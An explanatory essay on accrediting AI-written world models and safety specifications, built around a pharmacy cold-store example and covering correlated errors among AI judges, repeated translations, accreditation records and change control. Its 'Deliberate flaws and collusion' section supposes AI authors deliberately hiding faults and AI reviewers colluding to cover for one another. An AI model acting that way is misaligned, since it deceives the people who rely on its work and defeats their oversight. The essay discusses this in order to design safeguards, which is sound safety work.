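The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded only that using several versions may help, but less than if their failures were independent. Every program was written from the same requirements document, so the experiment also could not reveal errors in the requirements, and a missing door would often be such an error.

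Engineers have used disagreement between programs to detect errors. According to Knight and Leveson, the Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. The crew could land without the system, so nobody had to work out in flight which program was wrong. The comparison gave no warning if both programs made the same error.

Experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare, as Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. For example, an assessor would need about 300 million tests without a joint failure to be 95% confident that two programs fail together on fewer than 1 input in 100 million.

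### How often language models make the same mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that interest in writing several versions of a program has returned because language models have made each one much cheaper. Researchers have measured shared errors in language models mostly on multiple-choice questions and judging tasks. Their figures are easy to confuse because different conditions apply to each.

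In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. These rates do not measure how often both models were wrong.

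That condition matters when comparing formal versions. If two AI authors write different wrong temperature limits, the comparison reveals a problem, and it misses only identical errors. But two authors who both leave out a door will usually produce the same result, so for omissions, the chance that two wrong authors agree may be close to 100%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are over all questions, including those they got right. Accurate models often agree simply because they are accurate. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The paper's score therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models, and also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. It is 0 for models that agree no more than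 independent ones would. Among 130 models, more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

Two studies from 2026 estimate how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%.

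All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in Kohli's main test, and were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. If the judges' errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and differed on the other 22, where comparing their answers would have exposed the problem. The items were often ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so error rates would probably be lower on clearer tasks.

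In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs, and on average they were right 92% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the same formula, the three judges were worth 1.4 independent votes.

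If two judges each err on 8% of the pairs and their errors have that correlation, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues also reported 60%, but they measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. When two such judges agree, they are wrong about 5% of the time instead of 8%, so their agreement is real evidence but not very strong.

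| Study | What the figure measures | Which cases count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer | Both models are wrong | 60% or 42% |
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement beyond chance | All questions | Rises with capability |
| Kohli | Correct answer | All nine judges agree | 90.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Same error, relative to independence | All pairs of responses | 7.7 times |

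Some of the shared errors among strong models may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, every judge that chooses the right answer is marked wrong, and these false errors make up a larger share of the total when judges make few real ones. Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of the labels and found little effect on the correlation, but they tested weaker judges, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. The result for the strongest models is therefore less certain.

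These studies are good evidence that a check by a different company's model is not independent, but none of them asked AI systems to write world models, so the figures for missed hazards could be higher or lower.

### Amazon's repeated translations

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks that translates text into logic more than once and compares the results. It tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's rules, such as its policy on employee benefits. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a policy, and the product turns it into logical rules and a list of variables. It also produces a report that links each rule and variable to the passage it came from and scores the translation for coverage and accuracy.

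The customer then reviews the rules and runs two kinds of test. The product generates scenarios to check whether the rules are right, and the customer supplies questions and answers to check the translation from ordinary language. AWS says several foundation models do this translation. Amazon's method compares repeated translations for logical equivalence and can return a warning that the translation is ambiguous. This repetition checks the chatbot's statements, whereas AWS's guide relies on the report, the tests and the customer's review to check the policy.

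The published success rates are Amazon's own. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) shortens this to "up to 99% accuracy". "Up to" describes the best result rather than a typical one. A checker must also reject incorrect responses, since one that approved everything would detect every correct response. The research paper behind the method, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, also comes from Amazon, where all but one of its authors list an affiliation.

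AWS states that a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture, and the same limit applies to the cold store. In AWS's example, a student says he can submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The product might approve this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. Several translations could agree perfectly and all miss the problem, because none of them can express it.

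Voting can also discard a useful disagreement. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from Amazon, compared ways to choose among AI-written translations of 20 security requirements, with experts judging the results. Taking the largest group of equivalent translations produced an unsafe choice in 25% of cases. This could happen with the door-alarm clause. If three AI authors count continuous open time and two count total open time, a vote selects continuous time, the weaker requirement.

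Their alternative orders the translations from strongest to weakest and moves down one at a time. At each step, a language model judges whether the extra situations that the weaker version allows still satisfy the original request. The search stops when the answer is no. For the alarm, the search would start with the total count, and the model would then judge whether three four-minute openings without an alarm are acceptable. If the model is unsure and rejects the weaker version, the result may be stricter than necessary but still safe.

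This method made no unsafe choice in the 20 cases, but with so few cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). In a further 152 cases, people inspected only the choices that an AI judge had flagged, and confirmed three as unsafe. Acar and Goldweber proved that the method is safe if the language model never wrongly approves a step, and checked the proof in Lean. The three unsafe choices show that the model sometimes wrongly approves a step.

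### What would make a second author independent?

An accreditor would need to consider everything the two AI authors have in common, some of which is much easier to separate than the rest.

| What the authors may share | How both could miss the door | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Both read a floor plan that leaves it out | No measurement in these studies, but separate sources remove this cause |
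| Prompt | Both receive a list of variables without a door | Changing the prompt style made no difference on one data set |
| Base model | Both descend from a model that tends to overlook doors | Two versions of one model, trained from different random seeds, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models |
| Developer | Both learned the developer's habits for simplifying a problem | A shared developer raised matching wrong answers by 2 to 7 percentage points |
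| Training data | Both learned from textbooks that treat a cold store as a sealed box | Hard to separate, since developers use much of the same public text |

The figures on prompts and base models come from Hossain and colleagues, and those on developers from Kim and colleagues. The most obvious rule, requiring a different developer, may achieve little among the strongest models. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

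Mixing strong and weak models reduced shared errors much more. The correlation between a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight judge was only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the estimated number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Low correlation doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because random guessing also produces uncorrelated errors. An accreditor who chooses a second author for its independence should also check that it finds real hazards.

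Changing only the formal language would probably achieve even less. Knight and Leveson mention an experiment in which one person wrote the requirements in three specification languages, and note that its independence was "syntactic only". If one AI wrote the cold-store model in three languages, it could leave the door out of all three versions.

Another option is to use evidence that doesn't come from a language model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a fixed grammar to derive the possible logical meanings of an English sentence, and accepts an AI translation only if it is equivalent to one of them. The grammar's rules don't come from the AI that wrote the translation, so the check is unlikely to repeat that AI's errors. The check can't determine which permitted meaning the pharmacist intended or add a door that the sentence doesn't mention.

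A source can be valuable even if it helps in only a few cases. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures of independence can miss this, because a vote matters most when the other judges are nearly tied. A thermometer log would not help the accreditor check most clauses in the cold-store specification, but it could settle whether something warms the store by 0.30 °C a minute.

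### Measuring shared errors

Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. For world models, an assessor could collect hazards from past incidents in other cold stores, give each AI author a description of the store, and record which hazards each one leaves out. The incidents should be ones the AI authors are unlikely to have seen in training.

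Suppose the assessor tests two authors on 200 such hazards. Each misses 10, and 5 of those are the same. If their errors were independent, they would have only 0.5 misses in common on average, so their errors are clearly correlated. When one author misses a hazard, the best estimate is that the other misses it 50% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. The assessor would need far more examples for a precise figure.

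The overlap between two lists of hazards can be used to estimate how many hazards both authors missed, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the lists aren't independent. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the authors find *a* and *b* hazards and have *m* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*.

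Suppose there are 1,000 hazards in the earlier example. Each author finds 950, and 925 of these are the same, so together they find 975. The formula estimates a total of about 976, which suggests that only one hazard is missing when 25 are. The estimate is too low because both authors find the same easy hazards, which makes the overlap large. An accreditor should therefore measure shared errors on examples with known answers, rather than infer them from agreement on the artefact under assessment.

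### AI systems as critics

A critic that finds an error is useful even if it isn't independent. If it reports that the cold-store model has no door, an engineer can confirm that in a minute, regardless of who trained the critic. A critic's failure to find errors is much weaker evidence, for the same reasons that agreement between authors is.

In audits by Browning and colleagues, AI critics found mistakes that expert reviewers had missed, which is encouraging evidence. But the critics could check against a precise source text, which a pharmacy seldom provides. The audits also didn't compare reviewers with a critic to reviewers without one.

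People also have to check a critic's false alarms. If a critic raised 100 objections to a large model and each took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 17 hours, even if only five were right. An accreditor might find that worthwhile for a power grid but not for a single cold store.

Critics tend to overlook errors they would make themselves. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models whose errors resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Using a critic from a different model family is therefore sensible, although the results on frontier models suggest the benefit may be small.

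Developers already build critics into the writing process. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates instructions for AI agents into formal access rules. A fixed program checks the rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and a language model judges whether they reflect the original instructions. The AI author revises the rules in response to both. This probably improves the draft, but the language model's final approval is weak evidence because the rules were revised in response to its criticisms, as with repeated back-translations. The accreditor should use a different critic for the final assessment and keep that critic's criticisms from the AI author until then.

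### Deliberate flaws and collusion

The calculations so far assume that errors are accidental, and use an AI system's mistakes on test examples to predict its mistakes on the artefact under assessment. That prediction would be unreliable if the AI system hid a fault on purpose, because the fault would not be a random draw from its ordinary errors. Two AI systems might both miss only 2.5% of hazards in an honest test, but that figure would not limit the chance of a deliberate omission.

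If the reviewing systems colluded to hide faults in the author's work, ten approvals would be no better evidence than one, even if every reviewer had done well on examples with known errors. Copies of the same model are a particular concern, since whatever led one copy to hide a fault could lead another to overlook it. Goel and colleagues mention that similarity between models might make it easier for them to scheme together, but did not test this. An accreditor can't use the studies of honest error to estimate how likely collusion is.

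Reasonable precautions include using separate developers, giving each system separate access to documents, and having humans control what each system receives. The accreditor can also keep each version sealed until both are complete. None of these steps shows that the systems are honest, so the accreditor should also ask what evidence would remain if all the systems were dishonest.

The proof would still count, because the kernel checks it without relying on the author's honesty. Thermometer readings that people collected themselves and the pharmacist's own list of hazards would also count. Approvals from AI reviewers would not, but people could still use any criticism they could confirm. Disagreement between versions would also remain useful. If one model has a door and the other doesn't, the accreditor can see that in the two files, whatever either author intended.

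## What would an accreditation decision contain, and when would it lapse?

Accreditation requires somebody with authority to decide that the proofs, test results and reviewers' findings are good enough for a stated use. Public bodies already make such decisions about models built by people, and their records are the best available template for accrediting a model built by AI.

### How public bodies accept models today

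The US Department of Defense (DoD) accredits the simulations it uses to make decisions, such as whether to put equipment into service. The current version of its instruction 5000.61 (DoD, 2024) requires the user to describe the kind of problem, how they will run the model and what sort of output they will use. The record must identify the model's version, the acceptance criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the checks and their results, the assumptions and limitations, and who made the decision. The instruction sets no expiry date, but it requires verification and validation throughout the model's life.

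NASA (2024), in version B of its standard for models and simulations, distinguishes the conditions in which a model runs from those in which somebody has tested it. A cold-store model that engineers have compared only with readings from days between 5 and 20 °C will still produce figures for a day at 35 °C. Anyone who used those figures would have to attach a warning stating which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this might affect the result. NASA also requires obsolescence criteria, which describe changes to the real system, such as a second door in the cold store, that would invalidate the model.

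For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a procedure in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) for models based on physics or other known mechanisms. The guidance excludes standalone machine-learning and AI-based models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. In a webinar, the FDA explained how to use the guidance with V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). V&V 40 calls for more evidence when the "model risk" is greater. Model risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

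The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers submit simulations as evidence if they show that their tools are credible. Assessors consider how accurate the tools are, whether they suit the purpose, and how much experience the team has. United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving use a similar scheme.

| Regime | Purpose | Evidence | Uncertainty | Developer's competence |
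|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD | A detailed intended use | Results of checks against acceptance criteria | An optional supplement | The record names whoever did the checks, but need not list qualifications |
| NASA | A proposed use, compared with the permitted ones | Records of assumptions, tests, limits and known defects | An estimate, a description, or a statement that neither exists | The report must give education, training and experience |
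| ASME V&V 40, with the FDA guidance | The question the model will help to answer, and how | In proportion to model risk | Part of the assessment | Not a separate factor |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fitness for testing a particular driving system | Verification, validation and management of the tools | Part of the assessment | Experience of the organisation and the team |

NASA's standard requires teams to assess a model's credibility and report the result, but it sets no pass mark. A team with a poor model could therefore comply by describing the model's shortcomings honestly. The person who receives the report still has to judge whether the model is good enough.

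### Questions that assume a human developer

Most of these questions can be answered whether a person or an AI system wrote the model. An AI system can label its versions, list the assumptions it recognises, and vary each number to see whether it affects the result. People can compare the model with measurements in the usual way. The FDA guidance excludes AI-based models, but the exclusion seems to concern what a model consists of, so it would apply to a neural simulator but not necessarily to equations that an AI system wrote. The guidance could therefore probably cover a model like the cold store's, which consists of equations about heat.

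NASA's question about the developer's education, training and experience has no useful answer when the developer is an AI system. For a human developer, the answer helps a decision-maker judge how likely they are to have missed something, since an engineer with twenty years in refrigeration would probably have remembered the door. The handbook that accompanies the standard offers a partial replacement (NASA, 2026). When an AI system serves as the model or plays a large part in producing its results, NASA wants evidence about the training data, such as whether they include abnormal conditions and whether the system has learned coincidental patterns. But developers often keep the training data private even when they publish the weights, and NASA acknowledges that this may make an evaluation "difficult or impossible".

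The handbook also excludes generative AI tools from its scope, so it covers a simulation written by a language model but not the language model itself. To fill this gap, an accreditor could consider the language model's results on stores whose hazards are already known and the qualifications of the people who reviewed the simulation.

NASA requires a rationale for every assumption. An AI author can supply a convincing one on request, but it may be unrelated to how the assumption got into the model. The accreditor should therefore accept a rationale only if it cites something a person can check, such as a measurement or a manufacturer's data sheet.

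NASA recommends reporting dissenting technical opinions to decision-makers, but an AI author that works alone has no colleagues to disagree with it. Its discarded drafts could partly serve the same purpose. In her 2026 programme thesis, Ammann wants the software to preserve abandoned branches of work along with the successful ones. If an early draft of the cold-store model had a door, an assessor could ask why the final version has none.

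### Why the original model should be refused

An authority should refuse the original cold-store model for the pharmacy, even though its proof is valid. A reasonable criterion is that the model must allow every temperature change that occurs in the real store. The model allows a rise of at most 0.05 °C a minute, but the temperature rose by about 0.30 °C a minute during one logged delivery, so the model fails. The specification also fails, because it sets no lower limit and permits temperatures at which one of the medicines spoils.

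A warning would not solve the problem, because warnings suit occasional use outside the tested conditions, and staff open this door every day. The authority could require staff to keep the door shut, but then the pharmacy could not use the store.

The refusal should list the faults and include the delivery log. Otherwise the AI author might add to its model a door that warms the store by only 0.01 °C a minute, and an assessor who had not seen the log could accept it.

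### A limited acceptance of the corrected model

Suppose the pharmacy installs the stronger cooling unit and the developer submits a corrected model with these invented figures:

- Heat enters at 0 to 0.35 °C a minute, which covers an open door and the greatest leak together.
- The cooling removes between 0.35 and 0.40 °C a minute.
- The thermometer may read up to 0.2 °C too high or too low.
- The specification requires a temperature of at least 2 °C and below 7 °C.

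The store starts the day between 2 and 6 °C. If the thermometer reads too low, the cooling can stay off until the true temperature is almost 6.2 °C, and in the next minute the store can warm to almost 6.55 °C. After that, the cooling removes at least as much heat as enters. If the thermometer reads too high, the cooling can start at 5.8 °C and bring the temperature down to 5.4 °C. The modelled temperature therefore stays between 2 and 6.55 °C, at least 0.45 °C below the upper limit.

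That margin is too small to cover a power cut. With the door shut, heat coming through the walls could use it up in nine minutes, and the backup generator can take ten to start. The authority therefore has to exclude power cuts from the acceptance.

The authority also has no good estimate of how often the other assumptions will fail, so it can't confirm the probability of 0.999 that the pharmacy asked for. It can instead reduce the harm from a failure. If staff check a separate temperature log before they dispense anything, a failure may waste medicines but is much less likely to hurt a patient. In V&V 40's terms, this reduces the model risk, so the authority can reasonably accept weaker evidence.

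| Entry | Record for the corrected model |
|---|---|
| Decision | Limited acceptance |
| Artefacts | Exact versions of the world model, specification, proof, proof checkers, controller and compiled program; serial numbers of the cooling unit and both thermometers |
| Permitted use | Deciding that this controller may run this store, provided staff check the separate log before dispensing |
| Excluded | Other stores; power cuts; stock that arrives warmer than 6 °C; damage from light |
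| Assumptions | The four ranges for heat, cooling, thermometer error and starting temperature; the surrounding room is never colder than the store; the cooling never runs for 45 minutes without a break, because ice may then form |
| Evidence for the proof | Two checkers with separate code accept it, and the theorem matches the assessor's own copy |
| Evidence for the specification | The pharmacist compared both limits with the storage instructions for every medicine |
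| Evidence for the model | Six weeks of readings, including the busiest deliveries, with no rise above 0.33 °C a minute; a trial without medicines, in which the cooling removed 0.36 to 0.39 °C a minute |
| Uncertainty | No estimate of how often the assumptions fail, so nobody has shown that the store meets the 0.999 requirement |
| Unresolved objection | The refrigeration engineer wants more powerful cooling, because at the greatest heat this unit only holds the temperature steady |
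| Triggers for suspension | A reading above 6.75 °C, which the model rules out; thermometers that differ by more than 0.4 °C; 30 minutes of continuous cooling; any change to the door, equipment, software or range of medicines |
| Expiry | 30 April, because no readings cover the summer |
| Signatories | The pharmacist for the specification, the refrigeration engineer for the model, a formal-methods specialist for the proof, and the accrediting authority for the decision, each by name |

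The engineer can sign for the measurements and still record her objection. The authority then has to explain why it accepted the remaining risk, and whoever renews the acceptance can see what she was worried about.

An authority needs both triggers and an expiry date. The triggers deal with errors that somebody notices, but some changes, such as gradual wear of the door seal, may never set one off. The expiry date limits how long an unnoticed error can last. When the acceptance lapses, the pharmacy should move the medicines or return to a controller it already trusts.

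### Tying the certificate to the installed system

An accredited model protects the medicines only if the pharmacy installs the controller the proof describes. Ammann writes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it concerns "the system in question, and not some other system". She names several fields that could help, including supply-chain security and zero-knowledge proofs, but thinks they need further work for this purpose.

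The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The record can list a hash for every artefact, so the pharmacy can confirm that it has the files the assessors examined. If the signatories sign the record digitally, anyone can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

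If the proof describes the controller's source code, it may not hold for the compiled program that the store runs. The developer can either prove that the compiler preserves the program's meaning or prove the safety property of the compiled program directly. A security chip in the controller can also report a signed hash of the loaded program, so that a technician cannot install another version unnoticed.

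In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes certifying individual actions before a system carries them out. A digital signature shows where a command came from but not whether it is safe. An AI agent would therefore attach a short cryptographic proof that its action follows an agreed formal rule, and the receiving system would reject the action if the proof failed. The certificate identifies the rule and compiler version, the action, the public data needed to check it, and the settings of the proof system.

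The method turns logic into arithmetic, with 0 for true and any positive number for false. Suppose the pharmacy requires the cooling to be on whenever the door is open. Let *d* be 0 when the door is shut and 1 when it is open, and let *c* be 1 when the cooling is on and 0 when it is off. The rule is then "*d* = 0 or *c* = 1". Gabbay translates an equation into the square of the difference between its two sides, and "or" into multiplication, so the rule becomes

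*d*² × (*c* − 1)²

This is 1 if the door is open and the cooling is off, and 0 in the other three cases. To check a whole day, the program adds the results for all 1,440 minutes. No result is negative, so violations cannot cancel each other, and the total is 0 only if the controller followed the rule all day. An inspector could check a cryptographic proof that the total is 0 without seeing the readings or repeating the calculation.

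Such certificates are still a proposal, and Gabbay describes the practical schemes as ongoing work. He also notes that a certificate does not show that somebody chose the rule wisely, that the compiler has no bugs, or that the right people controlled the proof system's settings. In the cold store, the door sensor could also stick at "shut", which would make *d* always 0 and every certificate valid no matter what the cooling does.

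| Method | What it confirms | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The pharmacy has the same file as the assessors | The file is correct |
| Digital signature | A particular person or organisation approved the record | The signatory understood it |
| Report from a security chip | The controller loaded the approved program | The right cooling unit and thermometer are connected to it |
| Cryptographic certificate | An action follows a formal rule, given the data | The rule is right and the data are true |

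### When the AI author changes the model

An AI author can write a replacement for an accredited model every day. NASA requires developers to evaluate, justify and authorise changes to a released model before releasing a revision. For the invented 100,000-line regional model, two experts needed ten working days to read the changes in a new version that altered 5% of the lines. If a version like that arrived every working day, nine more would be waiting when they finished the first.

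Full reassessment is the safest response to a change but the least practical. It makes sense when the purpose changes, because all the old evidence was about a different use. If a manufacturer wants to use the cold-store model for a blood bank, the authority should start again.

Change-impact analysis identifies which evidence still applies after a change. If the AI author shortens a proof without changing the theorem, the proof checkers have to run again, but the thermometer readings remain valid. If it lowers the figure for maximum warming through the door from 0.30 to 0.20 °C a minute, the proof becomes easier and will pass even if the new figure is wrong, so somebody must compare that figure with the delivery log. Ammann wants software that rechecks only what a change affects. That would greatly reduce the work of repeating the proofs, but it would not collect new readings from the store.

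A third option is to approve some changes in advance. The FDA does this for medical devices, including AI-enabled ones, with predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

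For a world model, a mathematical test can help decide which changes to approve in advance. The controller must stay the same, the new model must allow every behaviour that the old one allowed, and the new specification must reject everything that the old one rejected. If the kernel then accepts a proof that the controller meets the new specification in the new model, the old guarantee still holds, because every behaviour in the old model also occurs in the new one, and anything that meets the new specification also meets the old one. For simple ranges like those of the cold store, a solver can compare the two models and the two specifications automatically.

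| Proposed change | What somebody must check | Suitable route |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter proof of the same theorem | The proof checkers accept it | Approved in advance |
| A wider range for incoming heat | The new model allows everything the old one did, and the new proof passes | Approved in advance |
| A narrower range for incoming heat | New measurements support it | Impact analysis |
| A controller that chills the store overnight | A new proof, and a trial without medicines | Impact analysis |
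| A different store or purpose | Everything | Full reassessment |

The reason for a change also matters. If the AI author widens the range because a thermometer recorded a rise of 0.36 °C in a minute, the accredited model is wrong. The proof for the wider range would also fail, since the cooling may remove only 0.35 °C. The plan should require the developer to report such a measurement immediately so that the authority can suspend the acceptance.

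The comparison must be with the version the authority accredited. If a plan let the AI author lower the greatest heat each day by 1% of the previous day's figure, the figure would fall from 0.35 to about 0.26 °C a minute in 30 days. No single change would have looked important, but an open door alone adds more than 0.26 °C a minute.

The authority could let the AI author produce drafts every day but release new versions only a few times a year. Any signatory should be able to suspend an acceptance immediately, but only the authority should be able to restore it. The AI author could also recommend a suspension, since a false alarm would usually do less harm than a missed hazard.

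### Who could assess, and who would answer for an error?

DoD assigns validation of some models by subject. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately, and the Defense Health Agency does the same for medical models. The signatories for the cold store follow this pattern.

Assessors also need some independence from the developer. DoD has separate rules for operational and live-fire tests in *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). An undated guide from DOT&E, the office that oversees such tests, requires the test agency to make its own assessment, and DOT&E must agree to the accreditation plan before the agency carries it out. At NASA, project managers define the acceptance criteria and a separate technical authority approves them.

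A small pharmacy could not assemble such a team for one cold store. The manufacturer could instead seek one accreditation for a type of store, and a local engineer could then confirm the assumptions that differ between buildings, such as the number of doors. EASA suggests that public authorities dealing with AI use a group with expertise in safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. It also advises them to work out which documents and access they need, and which questions require an independent assessor.

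Nobody can sue an AI author or take away its professional licence, so people and organisations have to answer for its errors. EASA includes responsibility among the questions that authorities should ask about advanced automation, but does not say who should bear it. The accreditation record could divide it as follows:

- The developer answers for everything it submits, including the parts that an AI system wrote.
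- Each signatory answers for the care with which they examined their part.
- The authority answers for its decision to accept the remaining risk.
- The pharmacy answers for meeting the conditions, such as reporting a new door.

If the model had no door and the refrigeration engineer signed that it covered all sources of heat, the developer and the engineer would both have to explain the omission. If the pharmacy added a second door without telling anyone, the pharmacy would be mainly at fault. The company that supplied the AI author might share responsibility, but its contract may require customers to check the output. Legal liability depends on contracts and national law, so the record cannot settle it, but a court could use the record to see who knew what and who approved what.

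### Does any current law cover these artefacts?

No law in force in October 2026 appears to set up an accreditation procedure specifically for AI-written world models or safety specifications, but some laws could cover such a model because of how it is used. If a manufacturer used an AI-written simulator to support the approval of an automated vehicle under EU Regulation 2022/1426, the simulator would have to meet the same credibility requirements as any other. Similarly, a pharmacy's duty to store medicines properly applies no matter who wrote the model of its cold store.

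The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. It regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, so it may apply to the company that supplies the AI author. It may also apply to a controller that learned its behaviour from data, if the controller is a safety component of regulated equipment. The cold-store model is a file of equations and doesn't fit well as either an AI system or a general-purpose AI model. An authority would more likely see it as part of the controller's technical documentation. The Act contains no procedure for accepting such a model for a stated use. In aviation, EASA says authorities must apply the Act coherently with the sector's own safety rules.

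The 2025 texts of two Californian bills dealt with assessors more directly. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify how well developers had reduced the risks of their AI systems. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither set out how an auditor should decide whether a world model includes everything that matters.

The other regimes have limited legal force. The FDA guidance makes recommendations, and NASA says its standard is mandatory only when a programme or office explicitly adopts it. An authority that wanted to accredit an AI-written model now would probably have to use its existing powers over the vehicle, aircraft or medical device that depends on the model. For the pharmacy's cold store, the owner and the developer could agree on a record like this one by contract, but that would not make it a public approval.
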